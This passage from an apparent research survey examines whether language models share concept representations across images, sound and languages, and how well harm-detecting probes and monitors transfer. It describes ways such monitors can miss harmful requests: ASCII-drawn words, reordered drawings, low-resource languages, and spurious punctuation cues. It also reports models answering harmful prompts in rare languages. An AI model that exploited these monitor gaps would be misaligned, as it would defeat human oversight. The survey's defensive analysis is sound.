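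The translation happened inside GPT-J. To find the neurons involved, the researchers ranked neurons by multiplying each one's activation by the effect a small change in it would have on the score of the first noun in the model's caption. They then applied the logit lens to each high-ranking neuron's output vector. One neuron was active on images of horses and promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Most of the top-ranked neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. Switching off 6,400 of them, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the noun's probability by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

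This is better evidence than CLIP that concepts learned from text can serve for images, because nobody trained GPT-J to match the two. However, the experiment measured only how images lead to words, not whether the horse neuron also responds to text that mentions a horse. That seems likely, since the neuron must have learned from text to promote those words, but about half of the high-scoring neurons promoted no clear set of English words.

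The 80% drop may also partly reflect general damage to the model. Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, used the same method to select neurons in another model, MiniGPT-4, and added noise to them. One caption for a picture of a bear became a long string of the letter R. Their own method edits the object out of the image and selects neurons whose activations change. When they added noise to those neurons, the caption described "a large, dark-haired man" on the same rocks instead of a bear. Their sample was small, with 90 images of 30 kinds of object, but this effect is more specific to the concept than the first.

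### Features learned from text that respond to images

Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations from text only. Some of the resulting features were still active on matching images, including features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure.

An autoencoder trained on both text and images would have provided weaker evidence. If the model represents "bridge" along one direction in text and another in images, an autoencoder with too few features can learn a single direction between them. The resulting feature responds to both text and images, even though the model has no such shared direction. This can't happen with an autoencoder trained only on text, because images don't affect the direction it learns.

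The table shows the difference in an invented two-dimensional example. The text and image activations each have length 1, and the joint autoencoder has only one feature for both.

| Angle between the text and image directions | Text-trained feature's response to the image | Jointly trained feature's response to either |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.71 |

A feature trained jointly on text and images responds strongly to both even when the concept's text and image directions are at right angles. A feature trained only on text doesn't, so its response to an image is a sign that the two directions overlap. The overlap can be partial, because the feature still responds at half strength when the directions are 60° apart. A probe with a threshold set on text could miss images that produce such a weak response.

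Templeton and colleagues also tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. They removed any English in parentheses. In every example, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. None of these languages is low-resource, and a famous landmark with a fixed name is an easy concept to share across languages.

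The researchers chose the four features because they were easy to interpret, so the examples can't show how common such features are. The researchers also couldn't rigorously measure how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present, which for a monitor would be the share of harmful requests it catches. They also found features for biological weapons and scam emails, but these may not respond to a photographed protocol or a screenshot of a scam, even though the bridge feature responds to photographs.

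The paper still treats the transfer to images as encouraging for safety. Images are very unlike the autoencoder's training data, and overseers need tools that keep working on inputs they did not anticipate. The paper calls the observation very preliminary, which seems right.

### Faces drawn in text

Text can also depict things visually. ASCII art arranges keyboard characters into a picture, and SVG code describes shapes, such as a black circle of a given size and position. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, a post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) searched Claude models from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5 for features that respond to such pictures. They removed all code comments that might identify the drawing.

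One feature was active on the eyes of an ASCII face, on the circles that form the eyes in an SVG face, and on prose about eyes in several languages. Other features responded to mouths, noses and ears, or to whole dogs and cats. A human artist's drawing of a dog activated similar features, so the result doesn't depend on Claude having generated the art.

These features depend heavily on context. The eye feature activates on an "@" sign only after characters that suggest the top of a head, and on an SVG circle only after a larger circle for the face. When the researchers put the eyes before the rest of the face, the feature was no longer active on them, because the model reads the code in order and nothing earlier identified the circles as eyes.

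In the human artist's drawing of a dog, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature was active. Moving the nose code after the eyes activated one. The model could also mistake one part for another. When the researchers took a different dog drawing, generated by a language model, and moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the eyes in the code, the mouth feature was most active on the dog's red collar. A monitor that reads features token by token could therefore miss a depiction because of the order of its parts, though later tokens might still contain the information.

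The researchers then tested whether the features affect what the model draws. They gave the code for a smiling face to the base version of Sonnet 4.5, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, and asked for a similar face. They had used ordinary sentences about smiling to find a "say smile" feature. Lowering this feature below its normal value produced a frown, and lowering it less produced a straight mouth. Lowering it also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. A "say cat" feature added ears and whiskers.

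Steering worked better with features that promote a word than with features that respond to the thing the word names. A feature that detects a smile well may therefore be less useful for changing one, and vice versa. The team hasn't yet studied how the model computes these features from the characters, and asks readers to treat the findings like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

All of these inputs are text, despite the word "modalities" in the title. The study shows that the model's concept of an eye isn't tied to the word "eye", which helps against an attacker who draws a forbidden word in ASCII characters. But the study can't show how a model represents a photograph of an eye, which enters the model as image patches.

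### Images and sounds in the semantic hub tests

Wu and colleagues tested models on real images and sounds. They repeated their first test, which had compared translated sentences, on 1,000 photographs and their captions in LLaVA and Meta's Chameleon. In both models, a photograph's activations were more similar to those of its own caption than to those of unrelated captions.

The researchers showed LLaVA images that were entirely red, green, blue or black, and applied the logit lens to each patch. In some middle layers, the closest of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary was the correct colour word more than 20% of the time, which is far above chance. But for most patches the closest token was something else, so a monitor could not rely on reading image patches as words.

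The researchers also changed Chameleon's activations while showing it an image with two colours. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the activations for one colour with the output vector for a new colour word minus the output vector for the old one. They then asked which two colours were in the image. An answer counted as a success only if it named both the new colour and the colour they had left alone, which rules out a general push towards naming the new colour. With the best starting layer, more than 80% of the 48 combinations succeeded.

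This is good evidence that Chameleon's later layers can use a word's direction at an image position. However, the researchers replaced the image activations completely. Later layers may be able to process a word vector there even if ordinary images produce rather different activations.

For sound, the researchers used SALMONN and 1,000 ten-second clips with labels such as "duck quacking" or "playing cello". Again, the clips' activations were more similar to those of their own labels than to those of other labels. In a second experiment, the researchers played the model an animal sound and asked whether the animal was a mammal. They added the difference between two animals' output vectors to the activations at layer 13, for instance to replace a mammal with a bird. The probability of "yes" moved in the expected direction. Because the answer names neither animal, this result is harder to explain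 as the model repeating an inserted word.

Like the test on translations, these comparisons with captions and labels don't check whether a photograph is closer still to an unrelated photograph.

### The modality gap

In CLIP and similar models, images and text occupy separate regions of the embedding space, a separation researchers call the modality gap. Training requires an image to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, and a model can do this even if all the captions are in a different region from the images. If the gap is only a constant shift, as in the earlier example of the shifted language, a linear probe trained on images needs only a new threshold to work on text.

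Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, tested whether the directions differ too. They write the vectors for an image x and its caption y as

x = z₁·φ₁ + z₂·φ₂ + …  
y = z₁·ψ₁ + z₂·ψ₂ + …

where z₁ is how strongly the first concept is present, φ₁ is its direction in images and ψ₁ its direction in text. Earlier work on autoencoders for such models had usually assumed that φ and ψ are the same. In these equations, a gap between the average image and the average caption can only arise if at least some directions differ. That conclusion depends on leaving out a constant vector for each modality, which could produce the gap by itself.

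The measurements don't depend on that choice, because the autoencoders in the experiments included constants. The researchers trained one autoencoder on image vectors and another on caption vectors from four models, including CLIP and Google's SigLIP 2. They then looked for pairs of features, one from each autoencoder, that tended to be active on the same image–caption pairs. Even when the correlation between two features' activity was 0.8 or more, their directions usually differed.

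Two features for baseball had a cosine of 0.58, an angle of about 55°. Two for policemen had a cosine of 0.50, or 60°. The directions in each pair are much closer than random ones but far from identical. In the earlier example of a probe with noisy scores, an angle of 60° would lower the AUROC from 0.998 to about 0.92.

Some of this difference may come from the method. Two autoencoders can learn somewhat different features depending on how their training starts, and a caption rarely mentions everything in a photograph, so a matched pair may not represent exactly the same concept. CLIP also has separate networks for images and text. An assistant processes both in the same layers, so the angles could be smaller there.

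The mismatch helps explain another finding, known as modality split. An autoencoder trained on both modalities often uses one feature for a concept in images and a different feature for the same concept in text. Lee and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, an autoencoder with enough features reconstructs the vectors best by keeping the two directions separate. With too few features, it has to merge some directions.

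Some researchers have therefore changed the training to encourage shared features. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) rewards an autoencoder for using the same features on both members of a pair. On CLIP and CLAP, a similar model for audio and text, this method finds more shared concepts than ordinary training does. But Lee and colleagues object that such methods can force two different directions into one feature, which makes reconstruction less accurate. They instead train separate autoencoders and match the features afterwards.

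A count of shared features can depend on how researchers trained the autoencoder as well as on the model. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes the similar point that two features can have the same label but different directions or different effects on the output.

### Neurons and circuits for one modality

Language models that accept images also contain neurons that respond mainly to one modality. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity of all 352,256 neurons in the small networks within LLaVA 1.5's layers as the model processed 23,000 images with detailed descriptions. For each neuron, they took the 50 image–text pairs that activated it most strongly and noted whether it was highly active on the image tokens, the text tokens, both or neither. In the table, a neuron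 is assigned to one of these four types if more than 80% of its pairs showed that pattern.

| Strongly active on | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Text only | 14.2% |
| Images only | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.5% |
| Neither | 5.7% |
| No clear type | about 69% |

One "both" neuron responded to doughnuts in a photograph and to words about doughnuts in the description. Another responded to zebras and to words such as "walking" and "standing". The researchers report similar trends in a second model, InternVL 2.5.

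These percentages depend on thresholds that the researchers chose. More than 5.5% of neurons may handle both modalities, because a large group had no clear type. A neuron could also count as responding to both without responding to the same concept in each, though the meanings usually matched in the cases the researchers examined. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of what each neuron in a sample responds to. For the "both" neurons, activations simulated from these explanations had an average correlation of only 0.235 with the real ones, so a label such as "doughnuts" leaves out much of a neuron's behaviour.

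A model can have neurons that each respond to only one modality and still represent a concept along a direction shared across modalities. Suppose one neuron responds to a dog in an image patch and another to the word "dog", but both add the same vector to the activation. A probe that reads the activation afterwards would detect "dog" along the same direction in both cases.

The same reasoning applies to circuits, the chains of neurons and attention steps that produce a particular result. A model could use one circuit to recognise a dog in a picture and another to recognise it in a sentence, and both could lead to the same feature. A probe could then detect the concept in either case, provided it reads a layer after both circuits have finished. The shared feature would be less help to someone who wants to change the model, because disabling the text circuit would leave the image circuit working.

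Xu and colleagues found neurons specific to text or images mostly in the early and middle layers, and neurons that respond to both mostly in the later ones. This is consistent with models processing text and images separately at first and jointly later, and with the finding that image vectors enter GPT-J in a form that isn't yet close to words. But Xu and colleagues didn't trace a complete circuit, and studies differ on which layers are involved. Wu and colleagues found that images and captions were similar in the middle layers, while Schwettmann and colleagues found their neurons in fairly early ones.

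The choice of method explains at least part of this disagreement. Sato and Takagi applied three ways of selecting neurons to the same model. Schwettmann and colleagues' method tended to select neurons in the early layers, Pan and colleagues' method in the last layer, and Sato and Takagi's own method in the middle and later layers. A safety team would do better to test probes at several layers with its own images than to choose a layer based on these studies.

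### Training on several modalities from the start

Chameleon is a better test than LLaVA of whether a language model itself learns to connect images with words, because LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP and had already learned from captions. Meta trained Chameleon on text and images together, in one network. Wu and colleagues point out that nothing in its training directly rewards similar activations for an image and its caption, so the similarity came from learning to predict the next token.

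The GPT-J experiment suggests that joint training isn't necessary either, since a linear layer was enough to connect images to concepts learned from text. It is harder to tell whether joint training makes the sharing more complete, because LLaVA and Chameleon differ in too many other ways. A fair comparison would need two models of the same size, trained on the same data, one with an attached encoder and one trained jointly throughout.

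CLIP's image and text networks were trained together, explicitly to match images with captions, yet they still use different directions for the same concept. This is a reason not to count on finding shared directions in other models. A single network is more likely to reuse directions, because the same later layers process both kinds of input, but superposition also allows separate directions for images and text.

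Chameleon is also far weaker than current assistants. The seven-billion-parameter version used in these experiments could reliably recognise only four of the colours the researchers tried, and couldn't answer questions about which country's flag had two given colours. If larger models share more concepts across modalities, as they appear to do across languages, results from Chameleon would underestimate the sharing in newer systems, but none of these experiments tests whether sharing between text and images increases with model size.

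Speech has received less attention than images in this research. Wu and colleagues used clips of animals, instruments and other everyday sounds, and did not test whether a spoken sentence and its transcript have similar activations. A spoken request could be easier than a photograph for a probe trained on text, because it contains the same words as the written request in the same order, and the model might convert it into something close to text in the early layers. But it also contains an accent, a tone of voice and background noise, which are absent from the probe's training data.

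The survey mentions work on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, but that work analyses slices of sound inside an audio encoder, which has no text tokens to compare them with. In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues asked whether neurons like the ones they found would also appear if a speech encoder replaced the image encoder. The same experiment with recorded sentences would show at which layer, if any, a spoken request starts to activate the neurons that respond to the written one.

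## How far the comparison between brains and models holds

Wu and colleagues named their hypothesis about language models after a theory of the temporal lobes, and researchers often compare multimodal neurons with concept cells. The analogy combines four claims about the brain: different channels converge in one place, single units respond to a concept in more than one form, damage to the shared place impairs every channel, and the distances between meanings stay the same when the language changes. Each claim has a counterpart in models, but some counterparts have been tested much better than others.

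### Convergence in one place

The brain has separate areas for seeing and hearing, so it was a discovery that both feed a common store. Developers build models to send text, image patches and sound through the same layers, but this leaves open whether inputs with matching meanings produce similar activations there. Wu and colleagues tested this with cosine similarity and found that they do.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, consider cosine similarity a poor test. They gave three models recordings of sounds such as angry voices and barking dogs, and separately gave them sentences such as "The speaker feels angry." They compared every audio label with every text label. Whether the labels matched explained less than 2% of the variation in similarity for emotion, speaker gender and spoken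 language, and at most 9.7% for animal sounds. Nearly all the variation arose because some labels were similar to everything.

Lin and colleagues measured activity inside the small networks in each layer, whereas Wu and colleagues compared the activations that pass between layers. The new result therefore doesn't overturn the old one, but it is a reason to look for sharing in specific units.

### What counts as a shared unit

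Researchers use quite different criteria to identify concept cells and multilingual features. Lin and colleagues' criterion for a "cross-modal concept neuron" falls between the two.

| | Concept cell (sleep study) | Multilingual feature (overlap measure) | Cross-modal concept neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | a neuron, or a few that software can't separate | a direction found by an autoencoder or similar tool | a neuron in a layer's small network |
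| Test of selectivity | responds to exactly one of up to 12 pictures | none for the single feature | much more active for one label than for the others |
| Test of sharing | also responds to the written name | active on a text and its translation | passes the selectivity test in both audio and text |

A feature active on almost any noun would count as multilingual, even though a neuron that responded to every picture would not count as a concept cell. The overlap measure corrects for such features only on average, so the share of features active in two languages cannot be compared with the share of selective units that responded to both a picture and a name. On the other hand, researchers have changed model features and observed the effect on the output, while the concept-cell experiments only recorded activity.

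Lin and colleagues measure a neuron's selectivity for a label by subtracting its average activity for all other labels from its average activity for that label. They rank the neurons by this difference, once for audio and once for text, and keep those near the top of both lists. In all nine combinations of model and task where they could run the test, matching labels shared significantly more neurons than mismatched ones.

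They then changed these neurons using a direction computed only from text. This could make Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the three models, report a "happy" speaker for every silent recording. Without the change it did so for 20% of them, and changing random neurons raised this to at most 45%. Across all models and labels, 42 of 72 such interventions had a stronger effect than changing random neurons. The weakest model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, accounted for only seven of the 42.

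This is the closest model counterpart to a concept cell so far, but a neuron that stands out for "happy" among five emotions may respond to many things outside the experiment, just as a cell tested on 12 pictures may. The labels also describe how a recording sounds, whereas a monitor of spoken requests has to detect what the speaker asks for.

### Damage that affects every channel

A good counterpart of semantic dementia in a language model would be a set of units whose removal damages a concept in every language or modality but leaves other abilities intact.

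Researchers have found something like this across languages. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) used English prompts to find 3,000 neurons for each of several relations (types of fact, such as a country's capital). Switching off one relation's neurons lowered accuracy on that relation in nearly all of the five other languages tested. Brinkmann and colleagues found a comparable effect on probes after removing shared grammatical features.

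Other experiments cause much broader damage. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) reports that switching off neurons shared across languages makes recent models far worse at predicting text in every language, often by orders of magnitude more than switching off language-specific neurons. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) set to zero the 1% of parameters that mattered most across English, Chinese and French. In one model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model in that state has lost language altogether, so we can infer little from the result about a store of meaning.

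The evidence lacks a crucial test, which is whether a model that loses a concept in one modality also loses it in others. Lin and colleagues switched off the shared neurons they had identified and found selective damage in 10 of 12 cases. Qwen2.5-Omni began to fail at recognising emotions after losing 1,618 neurons chosen for that task, but began to fail at other tasks only after losing 71,812. All of these tasks used audio, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model also lost its understanding of the written word "angry", as it would have to for the comparison with semantic dementia to hold.

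Patients with semantic dementia also differ from damaged models in that their brains keep learning as the disease progresses. In *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, Jarvis, Klar and Klein (2025) deleted neurons from a small network that had learned the properties of various objects. The network made the errors typical of the disease, such as confusing categories, only if training continued between deletions. Most experiments on language models remove units once and test the model immediately. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares damaged models with people who have lost language after brain injury, and finds that both show the same individual symptoms but in strikingly different combinations.

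### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) takes the claim about distances much further. It proposes that separately trained networks are converging on the same representation, even when one learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the shared representation would be a statistical model of the world that produces them. The paper argues that few representations work for many tasks at once, so training a network on more tasks leaves fewer that would work. Larger networks should also be better at finding the best one.

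They prove convergence for an idealised case. Some training methods give two items a and b similar vectors if they occur together more often than chance would predict:

f(a)·f(b) ≈ log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))] + constant

A network trained on images and one trained on text would learn the same similarities if every event in the world produced exactly one image and one sentence, because dogs and leads, for example, would then occur together equally often in both. Real images and sentences don't correspond one to one. Among their own limitations, Huh and colleagues include the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to photograph.

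Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, a vision model picks the most similar other images, and a language model picks the captions most similar to that image's caption. The score is the share of items on both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. With lists of ten, a score of 0.16 means fewer than two items in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or weak agreement.

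Critics have mostly questioned the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several common measures give larger models higher scores even when the representations are unrelated. One reason is that larger models have wider activations. For unrelated representations with d₁ and d₂ entries, measured on n items, the expected sum of squared covariances is d₁·d₂/(n − 1) under simple assumptions, so it grows with width. Another reason is that researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

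To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which image and counted only the similarity above what shuffled pairs produce. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares how two representations arrange the same items overall, with 1 for identical arrangements. After the correction, its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models' representations increasingly match in which items are close together, but not in the distances between them.

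Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even this overstates how much the models agree. The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are the closest 1%, so two models can pick the same ones simply because nothing closer is available. When they searched 15 million items instead, the share of neighbours that an image model and a language model had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of models for the same modality still shared 35% to 62%. In a large collection, the image model might match a photo of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the photo's caption with a caption about the same make of car. Recent language models also no longer follow the original trend on reasoning benchmarks.

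*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defends a broader kind of agreement. The researchers connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models had in common. This overlap remained after the correction for size and generally grew with model capacity, so agreement about which items are related extends beyond close neighbours. But the overlap was substantially weaker when the lengths of the links also had to match, which is consistent with what Gröger and colleagues found about distances.

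Some objections are philosophical. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. A unit that responds to dogs and sometimes to foxes might represent dogs and respond to foxes by mistake, or it might represent "dog or fox". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across modalities but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations can't converge to the events behind the data, because those events are not themselves a representation.

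This dispute is mainly about separate networks for images and text. A monitor reads a single network whose later layers process both, so images and text could share more of their representations there. But if those representations match on topics and differ in how they arrange finer distinctions, a monitor's probe could transfer well from one modality to the other when tested against ordinary chat, yet fail on matched negatives.

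### Predicting brain activity with models

Some researchers use encoding models to compare networks and brains directly. An encoding model is a formula, usually linear, that predicts the activity of each small cube of brain tissue from a network's activations for the same story or film. Tang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Brain encoding models based on multimodal transformers*, tested whether such formulas transfer between modalities. They used scans of five people who listened to about two hours of stories and watched two hours of film clips. The activations came from BridgeTower, a network trained on captioned images.

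Formulas fitted to stories predicted brain responses to films in many areas outside the visual cortex, often nearly as well as formulas fitted to films. Formulas fitted to films were less good at predicting responses to stories. The films showed mostly concrete things in clips of 10 to 20 seconds, while the stories also contained abstract ideas and ran for at least ten minutes. The difference may therefore come from the material rather than from how the brain represents words and pictures.

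In the visual cortex, activity tended to fall where the formula predicted a rise. Tang and colleagues used separate data to find the affected cubes and reversed the sign of the predictions there. This raised the average correlation for stories to films from 0.005 to 0.023 across the whole cortex, including areas that have little to do with meaning. A harm probe could in principle fail in the same way, by ranking harmless images above harmful ones.

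The experiment doesn't show that BridgeTower has one shared code for text and images. The researchers first had to fit a linear conversion between its text and image activations, using captioned photographs. Two networks trained separately on text and images did almost as well with the same kind of conversion, scoring 0.022.

*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) compares ten models with brain scans of 16 people who thought about 180 concepts. The participants saw the word for each concept in sentences and, separately, with pictures. The researchers calculated the distance between every pair of concepts in a model and in the brain, then correlated the two sets of distances. The highest correlation was 0.10 for words in sentences and 0.48 for words with pictures.

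Models trained on images and text usually matched the brain better than text-only ones. For some, including CLIP and LLaVA, much of this advantage disappeared when the researchers withheld the picture, so it came more from the picture than from the learned concept. VisualBERT and LXMERT, two models from 2019, generally matched the brain better than newer models that are far more capable at most tasks.

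*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the ideal representation proposed by the Platonic hypothesis, whatever moves models towards it should also make them more similar to brains. Cui and colleagues found no consistent improvement in this similarity between models of about 7 and 14 billion parameters. That result fits poorly with the hypothesis, though the range of model sizes is narrow.

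Cui and colleagues also used their damaged models to predict scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. Damage to the shared parameters lowered the predictions' correlation with brain activity by 60%. Damage to language-specific parameters had smaller effects, strongest for native speakers of the matching language. The researchers infer a shared backbone with specialised parts. But the correlation could also have fallen because a model that can no longer predict text will be bad at predicting almost anything. They acknowledge that their comparison with randomly damaged models doesn't fully rule this out.

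### High scores without shared structure

To test how much of an alignment score reflects the brain, Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained small language models to arrange 627 sentences as brain scans did. Training raised the smallest model's alignment score, measured by CKA, from 0.10 to 0.34. That looks impressive because two independent halves of the participants agreed at only about 0.54.

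Rahbar then repeated the training with the scans shuffled, so that each sentence was paired with the scan for a different sentence. The score still reached 0.31, and random noise in place of the scans gave the same result. Across three model sizes, training on shuffled scans or noise reproduced 83% to 92% of the score from correctly matched scans. The part of the score that depended on correct matching was small but reliable, at 0.03 to 0.07.

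Unrelated data can score well because of how the measure works. Rahbar had compressed the scans to 128 dimensions. Two unrelated sets of data with k dimensions and n items overlap by about k/n, which here is 128/627, or 0.20. The real and shuffled scans scored the same 0.20 against each other. With 256 dimensions, the expected overlap would be 0.41. This baseline applies to comparisons between two such targets, so it can't simply be subtracted from a model's score. Training models to match the brain data also didn't detectably improve their grammar. The smallest model scored 74.5% on a test of English sentences, against 74.1% without the brain data.

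The other half of the paper concerns transfer between languages. For each of 17 languages, Rahbar trained a probe on the middle layer of XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model, to tell whether a verb agreed with its subject. Rahbar then tested each probe on the other 16 languages, for a total of 272 ordered pairs. Probes transferred less well between languages whose grammars differed more, with a correlation of −0.66.

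However, the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better than chance in their own languages. A probe that can't detect agreement errors in Hindi can't be expected to detect them in French. Without these four languages, the correlation weakened to −0.47. The change doesn't measure the error caused by the bad probes, because the four languages are also among the most distant, and removing them narrows the range of distances. Rahbar concludes that this sample can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of bad probes.

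Large tables of transfer results between languages can also mislead, because pairs that share a language are not independent. Adding one language's probe direction to the activations for another language made the model prefer grammatical sentences more strongly, on average. This benefit seemed to shrink as the distance between the languages grew, with p = 0.0006 when all 272 pairs were treated as independent. But the pairs come from only 17 languages, and treating the languages as the units gave p = 0.155.

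### What the analogy can support

Even real similarity between a model and the brain can't establish that a monitor transfers. CKA and comparisons of distances between activations give the same score when one set of activations is rotated. A model could therefore match the brain perfectly by these measures in both English and Amharic, even if a probe trained on English performed at chance in Amharic.

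The brain findings are also mixed. Someone could cite the scans of bilingual people's cortex to argue that monitors transfer between languages, or the recordings from the hippocampus to question it. Neither kind of evidence shows where a particular model represents harm, which cues its probe learned or where its developers set the threshold.

Brain research is more useful as a source of experiments. The different axes in the hippocampus are a reason to measure directions in a model separately from distances. The reversed predictions in the visual cortex are a reason to check for scores far below chance, which a team might otherwise dismiss as a failure to transfer. Semantic aphasia, in which people seem to keep knowledge they can't use, suggests testing whether a model that complies with a harmful request has recognised the request as harmful, as Aziz and colleagues did.

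## Harm detectors trained in one language and tested in others

Assistants refuse fewer harmful requests in rare languages than in English. When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba, a probe on its activations can still detect the harm, but only if the activations represent it. In 2026, two groups of researchers used probes to test whether activations represent harm in such cases. They reached opposite conclusions, largely because they tested with different harmless prompts.

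### Refusals and harm scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues tested three open models on translated prompts in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten were high-resource (more than 1%) and seven were medium-resource (0.1% to 1%). The low-resource languages, each below 0.1%, were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a list of 520 blunt instructions, and two similar collections. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

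| Model | Harmful prompts refused, high-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Harmless prompts refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Some cases are far from the averages. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals had no visible connection to whether a prompt was harmful.

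OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged which responses were refusals. People who checked 600 of its decisions in low-resource languages agreed with 92.5%. It counted 146 refusals where people counted 127, so the real refusal rates are probably a little lower than the table shows. Other automatic judges may be less reliable. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) compares two, which agreed with each other on at least 90% of responses in English, Chinese, Italian and Thai, but on only 72% on average in six lower-resource languages, including Swahili and Bengali.

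To find out whether the models recognised harm without refusing, Aziz and colleagues computed one harm direction from the ten high-resource languages together. As usual, this is the scaled difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, here at the last token:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The harm score of a new prompt is s(x) = h(x)·v, where h(x) is the prompt's activation. In an invented example, the average activation is (3, 5) for harmful prompts and (0, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with the activation (2, 2) then scores 2.8.

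Harmful prompts in low-resource languages still mostly ranked above harmless ones along this direction, but they scored lower on average than harmful prompts in high-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often recognise harm in these languages, but that the signal is below the range in which they refuse. To check this, they strengthened the signal by adding multiples of v to Qwen's activations, which restored many refusals. Low-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones. Qwen still answered some prompts, so low scores can't be the whole explanation.

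### Resetting the threshold with a few examples

When scores fall but the ranking survives, a monitor needs only a lower threshold, as in the earlier example of the shifted language. Aziz and colleagues chose one for each low-resource language with a few labelled prompts, the same number of each kind. They picked the threshold with the highest F1, a common measure of a classifier's quality:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

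TP is the number of harmful prompts the classifier flags, FP the number of harmless prompts it flags, and FN the number of harmful prompts it misses. Suppose the threshold from high-resource languages is 1.0, two harmful Swahili prompts score 0.7 and 0.9, and two harmless ones score 0.1 and 0.4. At 1.0 the classifier misses both harmful prompts, so F1 is 0. Any threshold between 0.4 and 0.7 separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, so F1 is 1.

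Keeping the high-resource direction and moving its threshold using one or two examples of each kind often helped. Computing a new direction from the same few examples usually worked worse. The high-resource direction therefore contained information about these languages that a handful of local examples couldn't supply.

Examples from one low-resource language often helped in another. For Gemma, a classifier that combined the harm directions of all ten high-resource languages reached an average F1 of 0.912 when its extra examples came from the test language and 0.908 when they came from another low-resource language. For Llama, the averages were 0.804 and 0.628. Examples from a related language, or one with the same script, gave no consistent advantage, but six languages are too few to find one.

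Aziz and colleagues also used this classifier to decide when to strengthen the harm signal. With 32 local examples of each kind, refusals of harmful prompts in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones rose by about three percentage points. Without any local examples, the method helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse than the unmodified model, so tests on Qwen and Gemma alone would not have shown that Llama needed local data.

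However, a few examples aren't enough to set a threshold for a deployed monitor. In the Swahili example, thresholds of 0.41 and 0.69 look equally good, though they could produce very different numbers of false alarms on real traffic. Choosing a threshold by F1 on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts also treats harmful requests as half of all traffic, when in practice they are rare.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

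Balani and Panda object that the harmless prompts in this experiment were too easy to recognise. AdvBench's harmful prompts differ from Alpaca's harmless ones in much more than harm. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points out that AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts usually don't, so a classifier that uses only punctuation separates them almost perfectly. Translated prompts may well keep this difference, so a detector could rely on it in other languages too.

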